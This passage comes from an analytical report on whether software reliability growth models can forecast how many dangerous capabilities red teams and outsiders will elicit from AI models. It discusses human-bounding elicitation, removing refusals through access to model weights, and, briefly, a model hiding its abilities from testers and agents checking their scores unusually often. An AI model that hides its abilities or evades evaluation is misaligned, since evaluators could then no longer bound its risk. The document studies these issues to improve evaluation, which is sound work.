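To forecast jumps, an evaluator needs to know how often new methods arrive and how much each one adds. The expected number of extra abilities is the number of new methods times the average number each adds. A curve from a single method contains no jumps, so it can't be used to estimate either quantity, however many runs it includes.

Even a record of several methods may not be enough to forecast what further methods will add, because jumps can differ greatly in size. Suppose five past methods added 2, 0, 3, 40 and 1 abilities. The average is 9.2, so two more methods should add about 18. Without the one large jump, the average is 1.5 and the forecast is 3. The right forecast depends on whether the next methods resemble the fourth or the other four, and five cases give little evidence about that.

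The exploit study is one of the few to compare several methods on the same model and tasks. DeepSeek averaged 5.95 capabilities on the 21 tasks when it simply continued with summaries. Three other published ways of managing its context averaged 5.89, 5.17 and 4.17. Only Kang and colleagues' own method did better, at 6.65. Most new methods may therefore add nothing, and a forecaster who counted only published successes would overestimate how often jumps occur.

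Records like this are scarce partly because developers tend to replace a model within months, before anyone has tried many methods on it. Evaluators could build them afterwards by taking open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, applying each method invented since, including those that failed, and counting what the original tests had missed on a fixed set of tasks. The results would show how large past jumps were for models of that age. They would be a rough guide at best for today's models, since the same scaffold may add far more to a strong model than to a weak one, as the restarts did for MiMo compared with DeepSeek.

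## When testers and later users search differently

A growth model estimates how quickly more testing of the same kind would find new faults. Customers care about how often the program will fail when they use it. The two rates match only if testers use the program the way customers do.

### Testing in the proportions of use

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, argued that tests should follow the operational profile, which in practice is a list of operations with the probability of each. His main reason was that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have had the most testing.

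His later article, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, shows how a team draws a test suite from the profile. The example is a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. The team had 500 test cases and gave 85 of them, or 17 per cent, to the operation that forwards faxes. Within each operation, testers group inputs that the program processes in the same way, such as all local numbers, and pick among the groups with equal probability. They then run the cases at random times, choosing operations according to the profile, with adjustments for critical operations and for those reused from earlier releases.

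The probabilities can come from an earlier release, field records or the business case for the product. Musa thought even a profile with errors was far better than none. He says that when AT&T applied his methods to a telephone switching system, customers reported a tenth as many problems and system testing took half as long. This is the inventor's own account, and the profile's contribution can't be separated from that of the rest of his approach.

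A profile can also be wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large system at Bell Labs whose testers worked from a profile. The system's reliability in a beta test, a trial before general release, still differed from the forecast, which the paper attributes to differences between the testing and beta-test profiles. Customers also differ from one another, so Juhlin, in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (1992), split the profile into one part for how customers set up the system and another for what they do with it.

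### A flat curve with a high failure rate

Let r be the rate at which testing exposes a fault, and s the rate at which the same fault would cause failures in use. After T hours of testing the fault is still in the program with probability e^(−rT). If programmers repair every fault that testers find, the expected failure rate in use is the sum over all the original faults

Σ s · e^(−rT)

Here are two faults after 1,000 hours of testing:

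| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate in testing, r (per hour) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Failure rate in use, s (per hour) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance that it is still there | 0.005% | 90% |
| Expected failures per hour of use | 0.00000005 | 0.009 |
| Chance that the next 1,000 hours of testing find it | 0.005% | 9% |

Suppose a program starts with 50 faults like A and one like B. Testers will find the last of the 50 after about 450 hours on average, and will then probably find nothing in the remaining 550 hours of testing. A fitted Goel–Okumoto curve would put the total very close to 50. That estimate is only about one fault short, but the missing fault makes the program fail about once every 100 hours in use.

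This could hardly happen if the tests followed the profile exactly. Then s would equal r, and each fault's expected contribution to the failure rate would be r · e^(−rT). Common faults would contribute little because testers would probably have found them, and rare faults would contribute little because they seldom cause a failure. The largest possible contribution is 1/(eT), when r is 1/T. After 1,000 hours, that is about 0.0004 failures per hour. Fault B adds about 25 times that amount because customers constantly use a part of the program that the tests seldom reach.

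According to Wood, Tandem's customers tended to find faults of this kind, in configurations that were difficult to reproduce in testing, such as a very large system running continuously for months. If a fault appears only after two months of continuous running, and testers restart the machine every week, r is zero. Tandem's library of old tests also became less useful, because programmers had already repaired the faults those tests could expose. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) lists the neglect of field conditions as one deficiency of software growth models.

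### Hunting for faults

Many testers ignore the profile and try to make the program fail, for instance by entering extreme values. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) asked when this approach leaves a program more reliable than the same number of tests drawn from the profile.

They avoid the word "fault", because programmers can repair the same failure in different ways and a program therefore has no unique set of faults. They work with *failure regions*, each a set of inputs that a single repair would put right. They assume that testers notice every failure and that every repair works. If a run in use hits a region with probability q, and a test hits it with probability d, the expected chance of failure per run after T tests is

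Σ q(1 − d)^T

This is the earlier formula with effort counted in tests. For tests drawn from the profile, d equals q.

With a single region, hunting is better whenever d is greater than q. With several, it is sure to be better if d is at least as large as q for every region, but Frankl and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. When it doesn't hold, testers may find one trivial problem after another and hardly improve the program, which the paper calls the "debugger's nightmare".

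In one of their examples, a program has one large region, with q = 0.01, and five small ones, with q = 0.001 each. The target is a failure probability of 0.01 or less, so the team must find either the large region or all five small ones. It has six tests and, when hunting, aims one at the part of the program around each region. The test near the large region has a 1 per cent chance of hitting it.

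| How the team chooses its six tests | Chance of finding at least one region | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| From the profile | 9% | 6% |
| Hunting, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Hunting, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 18% |
| Hunting, 50% chance for each small region | 97% | 4% |

In the last row, a test that the hunters aim at a small region is 500 times as likely to hit it as a single run by a user. The hunters nearly always find something, but they reach the target less often than a team that follows the profile and usually finds nothing. Ranking the two teams by their number of discoveries would therefore put the worse one first.

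The better method can also change during testing. Another example has one large region that hunters find easily and 19 small ones that they almost never find. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.0023 with hunting and 0.0025 with the profile. The two are equal after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000 tests, the probability is 0.0019 with hunting and 0.0007 with the profile.

These numbers are invented, and no one knows how often real programs resemble them. Frankl and colleagues give a clear reason to hunt for bugs when a program is already very reliable, since tests drawn from the operational profile would almost never fail. But hunting cannot show how reliable the program has become. Frankl and colleagues also measure a failure's importance only by its frequency, so a team worried about rare but disastrous failures would have to apply the formula to those failures separately.

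### An attacker needs one success

An ordinary user meets a fault by accident, at the rate s, whereas an attacker searches for any fault that works and can then use it as often as they like. The operational profile is then no use for estimating the risk, because an attacker may start with an input that no customer would ever enter.

Testers may search much longer than an attacker and still not prevent an attack, because they need to find every exploitable fault and the attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable faults, and each hour of searching, by anyone, has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given fault. After 100,000 hours, the testers will have found about 95. An attacker who then searches for 1,000 hours, a hundredth as long, will find an average of 0.9 faults that the testers missed, which gives a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one.

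The closest precedent for modelling such searches is the *vulnerability discovery model*, a growth curve for the security flaws reported after a program's release. Alhazmi and Malaiya point out in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* that, unlike in testing, many of the finders are outsiders, some of them criminals, and their effort depends on how many people use the program. Nobody records that effort, so most of the models use calendar time.

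Some of the models are familiar curves under new names. One is the Goel–Okumoto curve and another is Musa–Okumoto. Alhazmi and Malaiya's own model assumes that attention to a program rises after release and falls when a newer version replaces it. If Ω is the number of flaws found so far and B the number that people will eventually find, then

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

where A is a constant. The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve, steepest when half of the B flaws are known. It fitted the 50 known flaws of Windows 95, which was near the end of its life. The 88 known flaws of Windows XP still lay close to a straight line, so several quite different models fitted them well.

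Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute a plateau on such a curve both to fewer remaining flaws and to fading interest, and counts by calendar month do not show how much each contributes. B is therefore the number of flaws that people will find before they lose interest, which may be far below the number in the program.

Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, ran what they describe as the first independent test of these models. They fitted eight models to 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, and checked both how well each model fit the data and how well it forecast the next three to 12 months. Two models failed outright. A straight line did best for releases less than a year old, and the logistic curve did best for months 13 to 36. Because a straight line has no upper limit, it can't be used to estimate how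 many flaws remain in a young browser, even though it best predicts how many will be found in the next quarter.

The counts were uncertain. One Firefox problem appeared as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US national database. Earlier studies had also pooled counts from successive versions of a program, which could produce a trend that no single version had. The code of one Firefox version could differ from the last by 30 per cent or more.

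One of the two rejected models is the basis of a well-known claim about openness. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. In his model, the rate of discovery after t hours of searching is about k/t, where k is a constant. If testers stop at T and attackers carry on for H hours, the attackers should find

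k · ln(1 + H/T)

Publishing the source code might let everyone search twice as fast. That doubles the effective values of both H and T, so the result stays the same. On a Goel–Okumoto curve, the result would change. Faster searching would favour attackers when bT is well below 1 and defenders when bT is well above 1.

Anderson measures t in effort, while the browser data use calendar time, so the poor fit to those data does not refute his claim. The claim depends more on the assumption that both sides gain equally. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) limits the claim to an ideal world, though some readers took it to mean that open systems are never safer.

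### Can evaluators bound what outsiders will achieve?

For AI models the two sides are far from equal, and each has some advantages:

| | Evaluators before release | Outsiders after release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Until the release date | As long as anyone has access to the model |
| People | One team | Anything from one attacker to the whole community of users |
| Tools | Those available at the time | Also those that somebody invents later |
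| Expertise | High in elicitation, but not in every field | Mostly low, with a few specialists |
| Access to weights | Yes, if the developer allows it | Only if the developer publishes them or somebody steals them |

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can train it on a dangerous task or remove its tendency to refuse. Publishing the weights gives outsiders a method that the developer already had. This speeds up the outsiders' search much more than the developer's, so Anderson's equality would not apply.

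If the evaluators are strong enough, their failure to elicit an ability might show that no likely attacker could elicit it either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, calls this *human-bounding elicitation*. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, tries to get dangerous performance out of the model. The best it achieves serves as an upper limit on what the real attackers could do. The argument needs at least these premises:

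1. The red team has more labour and skill than the attackers it stands in for.
2. The model and the conditions of its use stay fixed.
3. Results on the test tasks carry over to the harm in question.
4. The model is not hiding its abilities from the testers.

Redwood's example for the first premise is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. The essay treats the fourth premise as a separate and harder problem, in which developers must bound how the model itself might behave.

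The second premise rarely holds for long, because people keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood accepts that no red team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community, but argues that the red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker. The developer can therefore repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. This requires the model to stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can't withdraw copies of the weights once they are public.

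A comparison of labour and skill also leaves out the number of outsiders. Suppose each hour of work has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a particular way to elicit a dangerous ability. A red team of 100 people working 500 hours each has a 39 per cent chance of finding it. A single outsider who spends 20 hours has a 0.02 per cent chance, so the team is far stronger than any single attacker. But if 10,000 outsiders each spend 20 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent. If that person publishes the method, every attacker learns it at the same time as the red team and can use it until the developer responds.

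A red team that is stronger than the attackers overall may still be less likely to find some ways of eliciting the ability. The bound is secure only if the team is at least as likely as the attackers to find each one, a condition Frankl and colleagues called very strong. A hundred good prompt writers may have almost no chance of finding a method that is obvious to a specialist in the relevant field. Redwood Research adds that people may find it hard to guess the best strategy for a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did.

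In several of the 2026 cases described earlier, outsiders found what other searches had missed, though none is a clean test of the argument. Kang, Gwon and Park got working exploits from two published models that had produced none when left to decide when to stop, but the study compared ways of running the models and does not show what the developers' own tests had missed. Outside reporters still found Firefox bugs in the month when Mozilla's own AI pipeline found hundreds, and experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness that was later discovered.

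After the red team finishes, a developer could test the bound directly by hiring people with the time, tools and skills of a plausible attacker and seeing whether any of them succeeds. But if ten such people all fail, the chance that the next 1,000 all fail is still only about 1 per cent under the flat-prior formula given earlier. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 19,000 hired attackers, all of them failing. For a widely available model, the bound therefore depends mostly on the claim that the red team was better than the attackers it stood in for.

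## Reliability growth models fitted to AI systems so far

California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report every *disengagement*, an occasion on which a car leaves autonomous mode because its software or the safety driver judges that a human should take over. Merkel fitted growth curves to monthly totals of these reports in 2018. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, then used the exact dates for four companies over the two years to November 2019. Their model gives car i on day t the failure intensity

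λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which all of a company's cars share. In Musa's models the rate falls as the program runs. Here it changes with the date, and mileage determines only how many chances a car has to fail. This suits a car whose software improves when engineers update it, however little that particular car has driven.

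Hong and colleagues tried the Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves for the cumulative rate, as well as a spline, a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern that never falls. The last four columns show how far each model's AIC is above the lowest in its row, so the best model has 0.

| Company | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
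|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.08 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.23 | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

For every company except Pony AI, the three standard curves stayed within the spline's 95 per cent confidence band, and Hong and colleagues judged them adequate. Pony AI's early record was hard to fit because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. For Zoox, the best-fitting Musa–Okumoto curve was a straight line, meaning the disengagement rate did not fall.

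The standard curves have almost the same AIC on Waymo's disengagement data, but they imply very different long-run totals. With the published parameters, the Gompertz curve gives a car driving 1,000 miles a day about 60 disengagements in the two years of data and only 26 more in all the years that follow. The Musa–Okumoto curve puts no limit on the total. AIC also doesn't measure how well any of the models would have forecast the next year.

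### Allowing for extra scatter

A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Pan and colleagues checked this assumption on the same 479 events. They added up each company's disengagements by month, fitted a rate per mile that changes by a constant percentage each month, and measured how widely the counts scattered around the fit. They then widened the standard errors to match that scatter. The intervals below use those standard errors.

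| Company | Variance relative to Poisson | Monthly change in rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.0 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.1 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 3.0 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.1 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Under the Poisson assumption, Waymo's trend was 1.9 standard errors below zero, already weak evidence of improvement. The correction reduced this to 1.3. The estimated fall is about 40 per cent over two years, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 72 per cent to a rise of 28 per cent. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

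Neither the constant-trend analysis nor the AIC comparison settles whether Waymo's cars stopped improving. The fitted Gompertz rate rises for about eight months and then falls by roughly 40 per cent, and a constant monthly trend would largely average away that pattern. But the AIC also relies on the Poisson assumption, so it can favour a curve that follows a chance burst of disengagements.

Pan and colleagues suggest that clustered events, changes in the fleet and the mix of routes may explain the extra scatter. A few unreliable cars are a less likely explanation, because Hong and colleagues found almost no lasting differences between cars from the same company. With this scatter, the usual margins of error should have been about 1.4 times as wide for Waymo and 1.7 times as wide for Pony AI.

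### A classifier under attack and a service that fails

*Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2024) fitted growth models to an image classifier's mistakes. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and introduces DR-AIR, a public repository that includes the data. The researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 small photographs until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70 per cent. They then altered some of the remaining 10,000 with two standard attacks, which add noise chosen to cause mistakes, and counted the misclassified images. They retrained the classifier on the altered images and attacked it again, repeating this for perhaps 30 rounds.

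The attacks varied in strength, so the number of mistakes depended on more than the classifier's progress. Faddi and colleagues therefore added *covariates*, measured conditions such as the noise level, the mix of attacks and the learning rate. Their mean value function simplifies to

m(t) = ω(1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_t)

where ω is the total number of failures expected from unlimited testing and q_s is the probability that a failure still undiscovered before round s remains so after it. Each q_s is a baseline probability raised to a power that depends on that round's covariates. If the baseline is constant and the covariates have no effect, this is the Goel–Okumoto curve with effort counted in rounds.

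The models with covariates described the mistakes more accurately than those without. In the published illustration, the researchers fitted the models to 90 per cent of the record and predicted the rest, which would be only three rounds out of 30. A forecast also needs future values of the covariates, which the experimenters could set but a developer facing real attackers could not.

Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services used on billions of devices. Yim argues that growth models with a fixed number of faults do not suit software that changes every day or week, because developers keep adding faults as well as removing them. The evidence is indirect. Yim compared the outage record with 56 standard probability distributions and concluded that one parameter was too few, but the Goel–Okumoto model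 already has two. The test on monthly data also did not reject a constant outage rate.

The forecasting contest in the same paper compared TimesFM, a large model pre-trained on many time series, with three simple methods: repeating last month's count, taking a moving average, and a regression on recent months. It did not include a growth model. Over six years, TimesFM's average error was 1.3 per cent smaller than that of the best moving average. In the last two years, when the counts were steadier, the best moving average had an error 13 per cent smaller than TimesFM's. The result is more about running a large service than about AI, since Yim attributed only about 3 per cent of recent outages to the machine learning itself, although more than half had no assigned cause.

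### Failure, repair and exposure

In all this work, researchers had to redefine the basic terms. A conventional program fails when it violates its specification, but *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models have no explicit specification. Someone therefore has to define failure for each application. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring exposure in miles driven or calls to an algorithm. The last row of the table gives the definitions that Pan and colleagues propose for AI agents.

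| System | Failure | Repair | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Leaving autonomous mode | Changes to the driving system | Miles |
| Image classifier | A misclassified image | Retraining on altered images | Rounds of attack |
| Machine-learning services | An outage of at least medium severity | Changes to code and operations | Calendar months |
| AI agents | For example, an unsafe tool call | Retraining, new policies or tighter permissions | Task-hours or tool calls |

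These choices can change the result. A disengagement depends partly on the safety driver's judgement, so a cautious driver can make a car look less reliable. Dangerous driving that nobody interrupts also goes unrecorded. Data on exposure is often missing. The AI Incident Database had 878 reports when Zheng and colleagues described it, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many systems were in use and how many incidents went unreported.

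*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that operational profiles matter for language models too, so anyone fitting a growth curve to a language model would need to state whose use the curve describes.

### A failure rate that need not fall to zero

The Goel–Okumoto curve assumes that repairs eventually leave nothing to find. Suppose instead that developers add ν new faults per hour while testers find each existing fault at rate b. The number of residual faults, R, then changes at the rate

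dR/dt = ν − bR

The expected number of remaining faults settles at ν/b, and from then on testers find ν faults an hour for as long as development continues. With 100 faults at the start, b = 0.01 and ν = 0.2, the failure intensity falls from 1 fault an hour towards 0.2. Testers should find about 71 faults in the first 100 hours and 280 in the first 1,000. The cumulative number of faults found has no ceiling, although the early part of its curve bends as if it did.

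There are further reasons to expect AI systems to have a lasting failure rate. Hong, Lian and colleagues treat the training data as part of a system's intended environment, so a car that meets an object unlike anything in that data may fail even if nobody has changed its software. Pan and colleagues warn that an update an AI system makes to itself can damage abilities it had before. A classifier may also have an error rate that retraining cannot remove. If it misclassifies 1 per cent of 10,000 images in every round, each round adds 100 failures and the total ω is infinite.

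This objection has less force for elicitation. A model that nobody changes during the test gains no new abilities, and evaluators count each ability only once. The car data, by contrast, include every disengagement, even when dozens had the same cause. A car with a single unrepaired fault could keep failing at a constant rate while its curve of distinct faults stayed flat. How well these growth models fit failure records is therefore weak evidence of how well they would fit a record of abilities.

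### The closest work on language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a growth model fitted to a red-teaming or elicitation log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel–Okumoto form as a limiting case for AI agents that rarely fail. It models a run as a series of jumps between states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, until the agent succeeds or fails. When fitted to half of the runs from seven controlled set-ups, the model predicted the other half's chance of success within a given number of steps, with an error of at most about 5 percentage points. The model forecasts how similar runs will end, not new discoveries, and the paper leaves runs from standard agent benchmarks to later work.

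*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of named failure modes in an application grows only logarithmically with the number of failures examined, much like a Musa–Okumoto curve. It presents this as an assumption and notes that nobody has yet measured the curve by drawing increasingly large samples from one application. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) plotted the discovery probability for units of text sampled from models. With fine categories, almost every unit counted as a new kind and the probability stayed near 1, so whether the curve could flatten depended on the choice of categories.

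The work closest to a practical stopping rule does without a curve. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper limit on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure. Their method works like a series of bets that the next session will show nothing new. To test whether the chance is at least u, the tester multiplies an imaginary stake after each session by

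1 + λ(u − Z)

where Z is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the chance really is u or more, the stake does not grow on average, so a twentyfold gain is evidence against u at the 5 per cent level. With u at 1 per cent and λ at 1, this takes 302 sessions in a row with nothing new. A single new failure would wipe out 99 per cent of the stake, so the full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points. It generally needs more sessions as a result, but testers can check the limit after every session without invalidating it.

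On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking. The sessions must represent later use or differ from it in a known way, so the method is a poor guide to what a determined attacker might find. It also does not forecast how many new failures a longer test would reveal.

### A retrospective test

Evaluators could find out whether growth models work for abilities by using elicitation campaigns that have already ended. They would need logs that record every attempt in order, with its cost, its method and its result. The test could go as follows:

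1. Fix the rule for counting a discovery before anyone looks at the later part of a log.
2. Cut each log at 30, 50 and 70 per cent of its total effort and hide everything after the cut.
3. Fit each model to the visible part and forecast the number of new abilities in the hidden part, with a 90 per cent interval.
4. Make a naive forecast that testers will keep finding abilities at their most recent rate.
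5. Compare all the forecasts with the actual count, keeping logs with an unchanged method separate from logs in which the method changed after the cut.

In Tandem's first release, for example, testers had found 86 faults by week 12, after 71 per cent of the eventual test hours. At the rate of the previous four weeks, they would have found another 31 by the end. The Goel–Okumoto curve through that point, with Wood's estimated total of 116, forecasts 13 more, and a logarithmic curve with θ = 0.02 forecasts 15. Testers actually found 14. Both curves were much closer than the forecast from the four-week rate, but each missed by one fault, so the result cannot show which is better.

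The Goel–Okumoto model still gives a usable forecast here when its estimate of the total is infinite. It predicts that discoveries will continue at their average rate so far, which is close to the naive forecast. Researchers should keep these cases in the comparison, since dropping them would make the model look more dependable than it is.

The choice of logs could also bias the result. If most campaigns ended because the testers had stopped finding anything, nearly every log will flatten towards its end, and models with a ceiling will look better than they should. Campaigns with a budget fixed in advance would give a fairer test. The number of logs also matters, because with only five, a model no better than the naive forecast would have a 1 in 32 chance of beating it on all of them. With 20, it would have about a 2 per cent chance of winning on 15 or more. The three cuts of one log share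 most of their data, so they do not count as three separate trials.

For logs in which the method changed, each model should produce one forecast without information about the change and another using its date but not its effect. The first shows how badly an unexpected improvement can mislead evaluators, and the second shows whether knowing about it in advance helps. Li and colleagues tested KnowSum, their estimator of unseen knowledge, in a related way, by predicting some of a language model's answers from the others. But they shuffled the answers first, which removes any effect of time or of a change in method.

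Some suitable records may already exist, such as the exploit-writing runs by Kang, Gwon and Park. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent set-ups and grouped them into 536 descriptions of failure modes. These could be used to test the method on failures if the order of discovery is available. But its software uses earlier failures to design later tests, so its logs belong with those in which the testing method changes.

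If the growth models beat the naive forecast when fitted to the first 30 and 50 per cent of campaigns whose testing method did not change, evaluators could use them to decide whether another round of the same testing is worth its cost. If the models beat it only at 70 per cent, too little of the budget would remain for them to save much. A model that also forecast well when the testing method changed would be much more valuable, but the jump in Firefox's security fixes is a reason to expect large errors.
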